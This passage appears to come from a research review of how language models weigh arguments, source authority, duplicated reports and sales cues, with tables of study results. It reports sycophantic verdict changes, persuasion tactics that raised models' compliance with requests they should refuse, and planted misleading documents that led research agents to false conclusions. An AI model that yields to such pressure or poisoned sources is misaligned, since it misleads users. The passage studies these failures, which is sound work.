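On matters of opinion, passing an argument through intermediary agents sometimes made it more persuasive. Llama-3-8B persuaded DeepSeek-R1 directly in 10.9% of trials. The rate rose to 23.5% with one intermediary and 31.7% with two, then fell to 21.2% with three. With two intermediaries, swapping their order lowered the rate to 22.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that intermediaries restate the argument in a style that suits the final persuadee. A simpler explanation is that the last intermediary was a better persuader than Llama-3-8B. The researchers could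 test this by having that intermediary try to persuade DeepSeek-R1 directly.

Smith and colleagues likewise found that agents with instructions to influence other agents could shift their decisions.

### Can models tell a strong argument from a weak one?

One of the experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated, originally from 2013, is closer to the 1981 design. In the original, people read arguments for and against either oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a US bill on legal status for immigrants who arrived as children. Each side's argument could be strong or weak, and some versions also included the political parties' positions. In the repeat, models rated the strength of both arguments from 1 to 7 and gave their own opinion of the policy.

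A good judge of arguments should rate a strong case well above a weak opposing one, whichever side the strong case supports. Of the seven models that answered often enough to check, only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed some of this pattern on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash showed it on the DREAM Act.

The models' opinions also followed their own ratings less closely than people's opinions followed theirs. In this experiment, the rank correlation between the rated advantage of one side and the average level of support was 0.79 for people and between 0.38 and 0.77 for the models. In a second experiment, the correlation was 0.90 for people and between 0.19 and 0.66 for the models.

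One reason for caution is that the original researchers decided which arguments were strong, so a model whose ratings differed from theirs was not necessarily wrong. Prior leanings on immigration may also have affected the models' ratings. All ten models were small or inexpensive, and several were old by 2026 standards.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested stronger models by making them choose between competing arguments in legal cases. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so both sides had a serious case. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each party, and twenty model set-ups acted as judges. The software assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would side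 with each advocate about half the time, but none of the judges did. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge.

An advocate might win because it finds a better legal point or because it makes the same point more impressively. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate compete, giving only one a summary of the arguments from the real case. They tested GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, and GPT-5.1, the strongest, each before four judges. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but its win rates were only 51% to 68%, and just one result was reliable on its own. GPT-4o gained more from the summary, as one would expect if it had been missing good points.

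Legal content therefore makes some difference. But when all four advocates had the summary, the gaps between them barely narrowed, so most of the stronger advocates' advantage must have come from something else. That could be rhetoric or clearer reasoning about the same points. Suttle and Lillis say they can't quantify how much each contributed.

They found another hint that content matters when they compared countries. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the advocate's quality affected verdicts more in American cases than in Irish ones. Models are probably better at American law, which would help a judge model tell sound arguments from unsound ones. However, there were only five cases per jurisdiction, and the advocates were presumably better at American law too.

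It is also hard to say which arguments should have won. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, which is little better than chance. The models ranked GPT-5.1 first and GPT-4o last. Both graduates also ranked GPT-5.1 first, but neither ranked GPT-4o last.

The number of arguments had no consistent effect. It was reliably related to the verdict for eight of the judges. Five of these favoured the side with more arguments, and three favoured the side with fewer.

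### The same argument in a different setting

The order in which two parties present their cases has no legal significance. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, the verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

Some of these verdict changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Only 11% of its verdicts changed when the order did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a clearer order effect. It gave its usual verdict 97% of the time without arguments, which implies at most 6% disagreement, but 18% of its verdicts changed with the order.

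The 58% came from GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning and is close to the 50% expected by chance. When given arguments for both sides, this model had appeared to be the least persuadable judge because it could hardly distinguish between them. When given only an argument against its original verdict, it switched 82% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped its original verdict 11% of the time when the prompt contained the facts and an argument for the other side. It did so 55% of the time when a user made the same kind of argument in reply to its verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user. GPT-5.1 switched slightly less often when the argument came in a user's reply, 11% of the time compared with 17%.

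In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether models could be swayed without any argument. They asked eight models to respond on a scale from 1 to 7 to 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm. In one experiment, the prompt included a position that the model had not preferred, and the researchers varied who supposedly held it. GPT-4o came to favour that position 91% of the time when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. The five newer models were much less affected, adopting their own supposed earlier answer between 12% and 42% of the time.

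In another experiment, three agents argued for or against the model's position. Two less capable models lost confidence steadily as the number of opponents rose. The five more capable ones held firm as long as one agent agreed with them, and two of the five held firm even when none did. This resembles social proof, but each additional opponent also added another argument, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments.

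Cues can also affect whether models follow their rules. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that using Cialdini's principles of persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% for requests that models should refuse.

### Losing confidence without changing sides

A persuasion rate records only the final answer, so it misses cases where a message weakens a model's view without replacing it. To capture these cases, Wang and Koch measured the probability that a model gave to each of the seven possible answers. They reminded the model of its original answer, presented an argument for a different one, and measured the change in the probability of the original answer, ΔP(prior), and of the answer argued for, ΔP(target).

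For example, suppose a model gives position 6 a probability of 0.90 and then reads an argument for position 2. Afterwards, position 6 has a probability of 0.60 and position 2 has risen from 0 to 0.01, with the rest spread over positions 3 to 5. Then ΔP(prior) is −0.30 and ΔP(target) is +0.01. The model's most likely answer is still 6, so a test that recorded only this answer would show no change.

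When an argument supported an answer at least four steps from the original, all eight models typically lost confidence in their original answer but put almost no extra probability on the suggested one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put none on it in 157 trials. When the suggested answer was two steps away, Claude moved 70% of the probability lost by its original answer to the suggested one, and Qwen-3.7-Max moved 80%. The models' average answers still moved toward distant positions, but they closed only 7% to 24% of the gap, compared with 30% to 50% for nearby positions.

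This could be a bias toward familiar views, or the arguments for distant positions could have been worse. To check, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for qualities such as persuasiveness and clarity. Adjusting for these ratings, length and emotional tone changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3% to 19%. But the check depends on a model judging arguments well, which Pate and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt, so ratings from people would be more convincing.

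The pattern did not hold for 17 factual questions on which the models were already fairly confident. Three of the four models tested showed no reliable effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max didn't move toward the suggested answer at all.

### Drift from long reading

A model's opinions can also change when nobody is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models to support or oppose statements on 51 political topics, such as gun control and a ban on single-use plastics. The models then read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered again. Between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of answers changed, generally towards the politics of the text. When the models did their own web research instead, between 1.7% and 10.8% of answers changed.

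Deliberate persuasion had larger effects, though on different questions. Over ten rounds of conversation about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when the persuader relied on information, and 64.4% when it cited the views of high-status people. But on a 0–100 agreement scale, the high-status views moved GPT-5 slightly further than information did (31.4 points against 29.4), so whether facts or the source cue worked better depends on the measure.

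Geng and colleagues tested whether particular passages caused the drift in answers after reading. They used software that scores similarity of meaning to find the sentences closest to each survey topic, masked those sentences, and repeated the test on a smaller set of texts and topics. Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts in full, and in 83% to 90% with the closest 10, 50, 100 or 200 sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the drift comes mainly from the broader framing of the text, not from specific information about the topic.

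For Grok 4 and the conservative texts, however, reading only the 50 closest sentences also changed 90% of answers, so either the relevant passages or the rest of the book was enough to change most answers. Arguments may still have played a part when answers drifted without the relevant passages. For example, a book's general case against government regulation is a reason to oppose a ban on single-use plastics, even if the book never mentions plastic.

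## How much weight do language models give to who is speaking?

A source's name is one of the easiest cues to test, because researchers can change the name and keep the claim the same. A model that changes its answer when the name changes may be justified, since expertise can be real evidence, as with the malaria specialist on the donation page. To judge whether a model overrates a source, researchers need to know how much weight the source deserves.

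### How far a source should move a careful reasoner

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing this advice if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false.

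Suppose the assistant that manages the charity visitor's giving budget is 90% confident, or has odds of 9, that a charity's nets cost less than $5 each. An adviser who is right about such things 80% of the time says that they cost more. The adviser had a 20% chance of saying this if the assistant's belief is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, so the odds fall from 9 to 2.25. The table converts the odds back to confidence and adds some variations.

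| Who contradicts the assistant | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, right 80% of the time | 1/4 | 2.25 | 69% |
| Two such advisers, independent of each other | 1/4 × 1/4 | 0.56 | 36% |
| Two such advisers, but the second copied the first | 1/4 × 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| One adviser, right 50% of the time | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| One adviser, right 20% of the time | 4 | 36 | 97% |

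An adviser who only copies the first adviser's answer should not change the assistant's confidence, because he would have repeated that answer whether or not it was true. If an adviser who is usually wrong disagrees with the assistant, the assistant should become more confident that it was right.

How much weight a source deserves also depends on what the listener already knows. If an assistant started out only 60% confident in its answer, disagreement from one adviser who is right 80% of the time would lower its confidence to 27%, so it should change its answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in nine models. The better a model was at a question, the more reliable a source had to be before consulting it helped. No rule based on the source alone, such as always deferring to experts, was the best policy for any of the nine models.

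Many real sources are neither independent nor exact copies, like two reporters who interviewed the same witness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much such reports should count. In their set-up, a source sends three reports, each right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are unrelated, three that agree should raise someone's confidence from 50% to 86%. If the reports are always right or wrong together, they count as one, and confidence should rise only to 65%. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, they count as 1.7 independent reports, and confidence should rise to 74%.

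### Nine experts against one model

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested how four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, respond to the same advice from different sources. The models answered 300 yes-or-no questions in each of three tasks: reading comprehension, general knowledge that takes several steps of reasoning, and moral judgement. The prompt might add, for example, that the user had asked nine domain experts, who all answered "no". The researchers varied the size of the group from one to nine and described its members as experts, friends or other language models. The group was always unanimous and was right about half the time.

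The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer with no advice and when nine advisers all recommended it.

| Task | No advice (range across models) | Nine experts, all wrong | Nine other models, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The models would have got some of these questions wrong without advice, so the effect of bad advice is the increase in errors over the "no advice" column. On reading comprehension, nine mistaken models added about five percentage points to the error rate, while nine mistaken experts added about 25. Friends had about the same influence as other models.

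Deferring to people labelled "expert" is not necessarily irrational. It would be if they were known to be right only half the time, but the prompt gives no such figure. If nine experts had worked independently and each were right 80% of the time, their combined likelihood ratio would be 4⁹, or about 262,000. Even if each were right only 60% of the time, their disagreement should lower a model's confidence in its answer from 90% to 19%. By that standard, the models deferred too little. But the answer to a reading question is in the passage, so a model could reasonably start with more than 90% confidence. Nine people who misread a short passage in the same way may also have conferred, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

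For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far advice shifted the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the reading task. Nine mistaken experts moved the natural logarithm of the odds by 7.97 on average. Bayes' rule gives the same shift for nine independent experts who are each right about 71% of the time, a modest accuracy for experts. The equivalent figures are 60% for other models and 56% for friends.

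In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave a listening model opposite answers. If the two advisers are equally reliable, their advice cancels out and the listener should keep its own answer. The listening models mostly did, changing their answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. When they did change, they sided with a human expert over the other model 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, but with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time.

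### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

A fairer test of rationality tells the model how often the source is right. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by:

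3r / (1 − r)

At r = 25%, the source is only guessing and the ratio is 1, so the model should ignore the source's answer. Below 25%, it should move away from that answer. Both models instead moved toward it, even when the prompt said that the source was never right.

Qwen and Gemma responded to a source's stated accuracy, but much too weakly. The effect of a suggestion on the odds should be 361 times as large for a source that is right 95% of the time as for one that is right 5% of the time. It was about 4 times as large for Qwen and 1.5 times as large for Gemma.

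The researchers also attributed suggestions to a professor, a friend or the user's dog. The dog had about as much influence as the friend, and on average it multiplied the odds of the answer it suggested by seven or more. A sevenfold increase would be justified if the dog answered 71% of exam questions correctly. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning included "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Even a source described as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model slightly raised the odds of the answer it suggested.

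These models can move away from an answer, as they did when a professor said that a particular option was wrong. They may have learned to follow any suggestion in a prompt. Guo and colleagues showed that this is possible by training a tiny model on an artificial task and rewarding it for following hints. It learned to follow even a source whose hints contained no information. Qwen and Gemma both wrote out their reasoning before answering, but this didn't solve the problem. However, both are very small models, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the test on large ones.

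*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with Bayes' rule by asking them to answer questions and state their confidence. On science questions, good supporting evidence raised GPT-4o's confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. Irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-3.5's confidence from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%.

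Evidence from a reputable source made the models state higher confidence than evidence from an anonymous post or a private individual, but their answers were less accurate. When the researchers instead measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, reputable sources were associated with higher accuracy. So it is unclear whether the models used credibility well.

The results for misleading evidence are harder to interpret. On maths problems, a misleading solution raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. This does not clearly show a failure to follow Bayes' rule, because the rule applies to confidence in a fixed claim, and Kim and colleagues measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that trusted the misleading solution would switch to a new answer and could be very sure of it without violating the rule.

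A source's past accuracy is often better evidence than its title, as long as it concerns similar questions. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested whether six models apply a speaker's record to new topics. Five extended a good record, such as accurate predictions of river levels, to other claims about natural causes but not to claims about spirits. The sixth, a Llama model, tracked the speaker's accuracy but did not generalise from it. It is sensible to limit a record to related topics, because someone who predicts floods well may know nothing about spirits.

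### Governments, newspapers and people

Retrieval-augmented systems rarely state how accurate their sources are, so the model has to rely on what it already associates with a source's name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured these associations in 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The study used invented facts and sources so that the models could not have learned the answers, or anything about a particular newspaper, beforehand.

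Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional Sarah Kim, and asked the model to choose between the two versions. The researchers used 7,440 such pairs and showed each in both orders. They defined a model's source preference as:

source preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

Here P(A) is the probability that the model gives to version A. For example, suppose P(A) is 55% when neither table has a source and 70% when A comes from a newspaper and B from a private individual. The preference for the newspaper is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes any preference for version A itself.

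All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. Overall, government ranked first, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social-media users. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social-media accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

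The ranking is reasonable for many of these questions. The invented government sources included civil registries, which ought to have people's nationalities on record. The ranking would be less reasonable for questions on which a government has something to hide, and Schuster and colleagues don't claim that there is one correct ranking.

They also found that asking a model which sources it trusts does not reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly preferred one kind of source when choosing between tables and the opposite kind when asked which was more credible. For instance, Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones in its choices but rated older people as more credible.

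### Copies that count as confirmations

Schuster and colleagues set one government table against three kinds of support for a conflicting claim. Models no longer favored the government source when the social-media version appeared twice.

| Support for the social-media version | Average change in source preference | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
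| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

The second row is the copying case from the example about nets. A user who posts the same table twice provides no new evidence, so the likelihood ratio for the second copy is 1. A second user might have checked the fact independently, which would be a reason to change one's mind. The models did almost the opposite of what Bayes' rule implies, responding strongly to a repeated table and only slightly to an additional name. Repeating a conclusion within one message had a similar effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

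Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, at least on one small model. The models had to choose an option without writing any reasoning, so some might have noticed the duplicate if they could have reasoned through the evidence.

Copies are common in the material that language models read. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy from another outlet in the sample. Many were agency stories or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection.

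They then showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by one news report or by three identical reports from different invented outlets. The table shows the share of 80 claims that each model accepted as true. For the last column, they told the models in the prompt that all three reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as a single source.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
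|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they had little evidence besides the reports. Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmations whether or not the prompt said where the copies came from. The increases for the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

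Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate of zero is lower than Bayes' rule recommends. Three copies of one story provide as much evidence as one report, so a model that accepts 64% of claims based on one report should accept about 64% here too. Gemini seems to have treated the note as a warning. Part of the gap comes from the forced choice between true and false. When Gemini could answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with a single report and for every claim with the note.

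The models also differed in what they treated as a sign of independence. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. In Schuster and colleagues' study, however, models including a Llama of the same size were swayed by one user's repeated table. The results may differ because those models were choosing between two conflicting tables, not judging whether a claim was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording, compared with 76% when they were identical. Treating different wording as a sign of independence is risky because a newspaper can easily reword an agency story without checking it.

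Some newer models can give copied reports almost exactly the right weight, at least when they have all the relevant numbers. Shao and colleagues told models how reliable each report was, which reports shared a source and how strongly they were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 and two older open models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, gave three identical reports about 3 to 5.5 times the weight they deserved. GPT-6 Luna gave reports too little weight and often just repeated the probability it had started with.

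Opus and Sol were also the only two of the six models with reasoning switched on. This may explain much of their advantage, since the task is a calculation that is hard to do without intermediate steps. A further test on Haiku supports this, as its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998 when the researchers told it to answer without any working.

However, search results don't come with a correlation coefficient. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence between reports only in words, Opus and Sol still gave dependent reports less weight, but they matched the exact probability in fewer than half of cases. They could hardly have done much better, because they no longer had the numbers needed to calculate it.

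A simple instruction to count each source once also has drawbacks. It helped Haiku when the reports were copies or near-copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports were not exact copies, because those models followed it and discarded useful evidence.

### Authority and format in research agents

Early work suggested that signs of a document's trustworthiness had little effect on models' answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 a contested question, for instance whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage on each side. They recorded how often the model's answer agreed with each passage, then edited the passages and repeated the test.

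Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made no difference or made a passage slightly less convincing. Relevance to the question helped. A passage did substantially better when the researchers just added an opening sentence saying it was about the question. They left out web addresses and publication dates, so the study tested how a passage was written, not whether models trust a named source.

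Source authority and format both made a clear difference in a test of deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write a report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that supported false conclusions on 100 research tasks and added them to the agents' search results. They attributed the documents to institutions of high, medium or low authority and presented them as academic papers, blogs, news articles or social-media posts. They counted a report as adopting a false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion.

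The open-source figures below are averages over two agent designs, each run on three models. The authority rows all use the paper format, and the format rows all use high-authority institutions.

| Documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High authority, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium authority, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low authority, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High authority, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
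| High authority, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High authority, social-media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that format is a stronger cue than authority in the open-source agents, where format made a difference of 23.5 percentage points and authority 14.8. In Gemini, authority made the bigger difference, at 46 points compared with 26 for format. Neither comparison is very meaningful, because the size of each gap depends on which institutions and formats the researchers chose as the extremes.

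Giving more weight to an academic paper than to a social-media post is usually wise. The format effect may also come partly from the arguments, since a document written as a paper is likely to include methods and figures that a post would leave out. A cleaner test would put the same text under different headings.

The difference from the 2024 results may come from how the studies were designed rather than from newer models being more influenced by scientific style. Wan and colleagues always supplied a passage for the other side and changed one feature at a time. Zhu and colleagues changed the whole document, named the institution behind it and left the agent to find any evidence against it. Running the 2024 passages through current models would help show how much the models have changed.

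Repetition mattered less here than in the experiments with tables. No agent reached a false conclusion without the planted documents. With one planted document, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average, and with three this rose only to 61.0%. These agents may have discounted the extra documents, or one may have been enough because nothing else they found addressed the claim. The number of documents mattered more for Gemini, which adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

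The agents' models were capable of recognising the documents as misleading. While building the collection, Zhu and colleagues had five models check each document with a search engine, and kept only the documents that all five judged misleading. Three of these models also ran the open-source agents, so models that had rejected a document when asked to check it went on to endorse its conclusion in a report. In terms of the two-route theory, they had the ability to scrutinise the documents, but the research task did not reliably prompt them to use it. Telling one of the two agent designs to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until corroborated lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%.

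## Which sales cues steer an agent that shops or browses?

A shopping agent may buy headphones because of one sentence in the product listing, and the user sees the headphones but not that sentence. A research agent, by contrast, writes its conclusions in a report, where the user can read them and disagree.

Other people control much of what a shopping or browsing agent reads. The seller writes the description, the shop orders the listings and awards the badges, and a designer decides which boxes are ticked by default. Often the model's knowledge also can't settle which product to buy, as with two similar pairs of headphones, so a slight bias can decide the purchase. Asking the model what it thinks is a poor substitute for observing what it picks. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, models' stated trust in sources was sometimes the opposite of what their choices implied.

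### Putting a price on a cue

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of a sales cue in money, rather than by the usual measure of how often a model picks the product with the cue. They wrote listings for six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines. The two products in a pair had different names but the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. One of the two descriptions ended with an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The model had to recommend one product by replying "Left" or "Right".

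The researchers then raised the price of the product with the extra sentence in steps, up to 26% above the price of the matching product. They ran each pair 24 times at each price. The sentence appeared on each product equally often, and the product with the sentence came first in half the trials. Any preference the agent has for one product, or for whichever comes first, therefore doesn't inflate the cue's average effect.

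They define a cue's price-equivalent as follows:

price-equivalent = the smallest premium g at which S(g) ≤ 50%

S(g) is the share of trials in which the model recommends the product with the cue when that product costs g percent more than its twin.

Suppose two headphone models cost $130 each, and one listing adds "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o, the study's main test model, recommended the best-seller every time. Suppose also, with invented shares, that it recommended the best-seller 53% of the time at a 12% premium and 33% of the time at 18%. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at 12 + 6 × 3/20 = 12.9%, which was the study's actual estimate across the six pairs. On $130 that is about $17, so GPT-4o would still recommend the best-seller half the time at $147.

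The table shows GPT-4o's results for headphones.

| Sentence in the listing | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent | On a $130 product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | $1 |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 70% | 1.3% | $2 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2 |
| A note that each unit has a printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | $3 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | $17 |
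| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | $26 |
| "The #1 best-selling model", over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | $28 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (twin: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | $29 |

The results were similar for coffee machines when the experts were relevant. A recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but one from "audio experts" was worth only 1.9%, so GPT-4o was responding to more than the word "experts".

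### Why cues that always win are worth different amounts

At equal prices, the serial-number note did about as well as the claim of 100,000 customers, although the note's price-equivalent was less than a tenth as large. When two products are otherwise identical, almost any cue can decide the choice, so the share of choices shows which product the agent prefers but not how strongly.

With no cue, each percentage point added to a product's price lowered the log-odds of GPT-4o choosing it by about 1.1. If that held for every cue, GPT-4o would choose a product with a cue worth 3% of the price over an equally priced one without it 96% of the time. For cues worth 10% and 20%, it would do so more than 99.99% of the time. In a few hundred trials, it would almost certainly choose the product with the cue every time in both cases, so an experimenter could not tell the two stronger cues apart.

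The effect of price varied with the cue, which helps explain the odd last row of the table. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose headphones described as kept by most buyers less often than headphones described as nearly sold out, but it was willing to pay far more for the ones most buyers keep. With the keep-or-return sentences, each one-point increase in price lowered the log-odds of choosing the product by only about 0.1. The wording seems to have made GPT-4o less sensitive to price rather than strongly drawn to the product.

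If experts really do recommend one of two otherwise identical products, paying somewhat more for it is reasonable, so a high price-equivalent is not by itself evidence of an irrational bias. By Bayes' rule, how much more is reasonable depends on how often sellers make such claims when they are false, which the model had no way to find out. Buecheler and colleagues therefore treat the price-equivalent as the combined effect of the information and its presentation.

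Only pairs of sentences that state the same fact in different words show the effect of wording alone. GPT-4o showed no preference between "25%" and "1 in 4" of shoppers, or between ratings of 4.8 out of 5 and 9.6 out of 10. But saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product is equivalent to saying that one in ten returns it, so the 22.3% premium between those two wordings is the study's clearest sign of a bias.

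The percentages are rough. For the claim of 10,000 customers, the estimates for individual pairs of headphones ranged from 10% to more than 26%. The 10% estimate, equal to $13, was for the pair that cost $130. Rewording the request to the model also changed the estimates for the strongest cues by several percentage points. The estimates are precise enough to distinguish a cue worth 2% from one worth 20%, but not to rank the top three reliably.

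### Differences between models

The same sentences had quite different price-equivalents for other models. The second column shows how often each model chose the more expensive of two identical products when neither had a cue and the price gap was 10%.

| Model | Chose the dearer twin | 100,000 customers | Audio experts | Few left in stock | "9 out of 10 keep it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% | 22.3% |
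| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Nova Micro | 44% | over 110% | 1.9% | 1.2% | over 110% |

A price-equivalent depends on how strongly a model responds to price as well as to the cue, so these figures don't rank the models by how easily cues sway them. Amazon's Nova Micro barely responds to price, so its enormous figures are weak evidence that best-seller claims sway it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, is very sensitive to price. It chose the expert-recommended headphones 75% of the time at equal price, but stopped choosing them as soon as they cost slightly more.

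Scarcity was a weak sales cue everywhere, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided it, choosing the nearly sold-out product only 19% of the time. This comparison used only one scarcity sentence, but other work also found scarcity weak. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had models choose between a real brand and an invented one with identical specifications, and added sales copy only to the invented brand. Models chose the invented brand 50% to 73% of the time when the copy claimed authority or popularity, but only about 10% to 13% of the time when it used scarcity or other sales pressure.

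Stronger authority claims didn't always help. As the claims went from subtle to moderate to aggressive, the invented brand's success rate with a GPT model rose from 15% to 69% to 93%. With a Claude model, it rose from 14% to 55% and then fell to 9%. A seller who tunes a listing for one model could therefore lose sales with another.

Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The top best-seller claim was worth 15.4% and the expert recommendation only 1.5%, yet both won every choice at equal price. Measuring choices alone can therefore miss large differences in the strength of cues even in models that don't write their answers.

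### Prices, ratings and nudges in a simulated shop

Real products are rarely identical. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that alters web pages just before an agent sees them. The researchers used it in a mock online shop, where an agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. Unlike the models that could answer only "Left" or "Right", these agents wrote out their reasoning before each action.

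The researchers tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, adding one of ten nudges to the first product, the second or neither. In the original pairs, prices and ratings differed by realistic amounts. A second set had equal ratings, and a third had equal ratings and equal prices. Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection.

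| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge, original pairs | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

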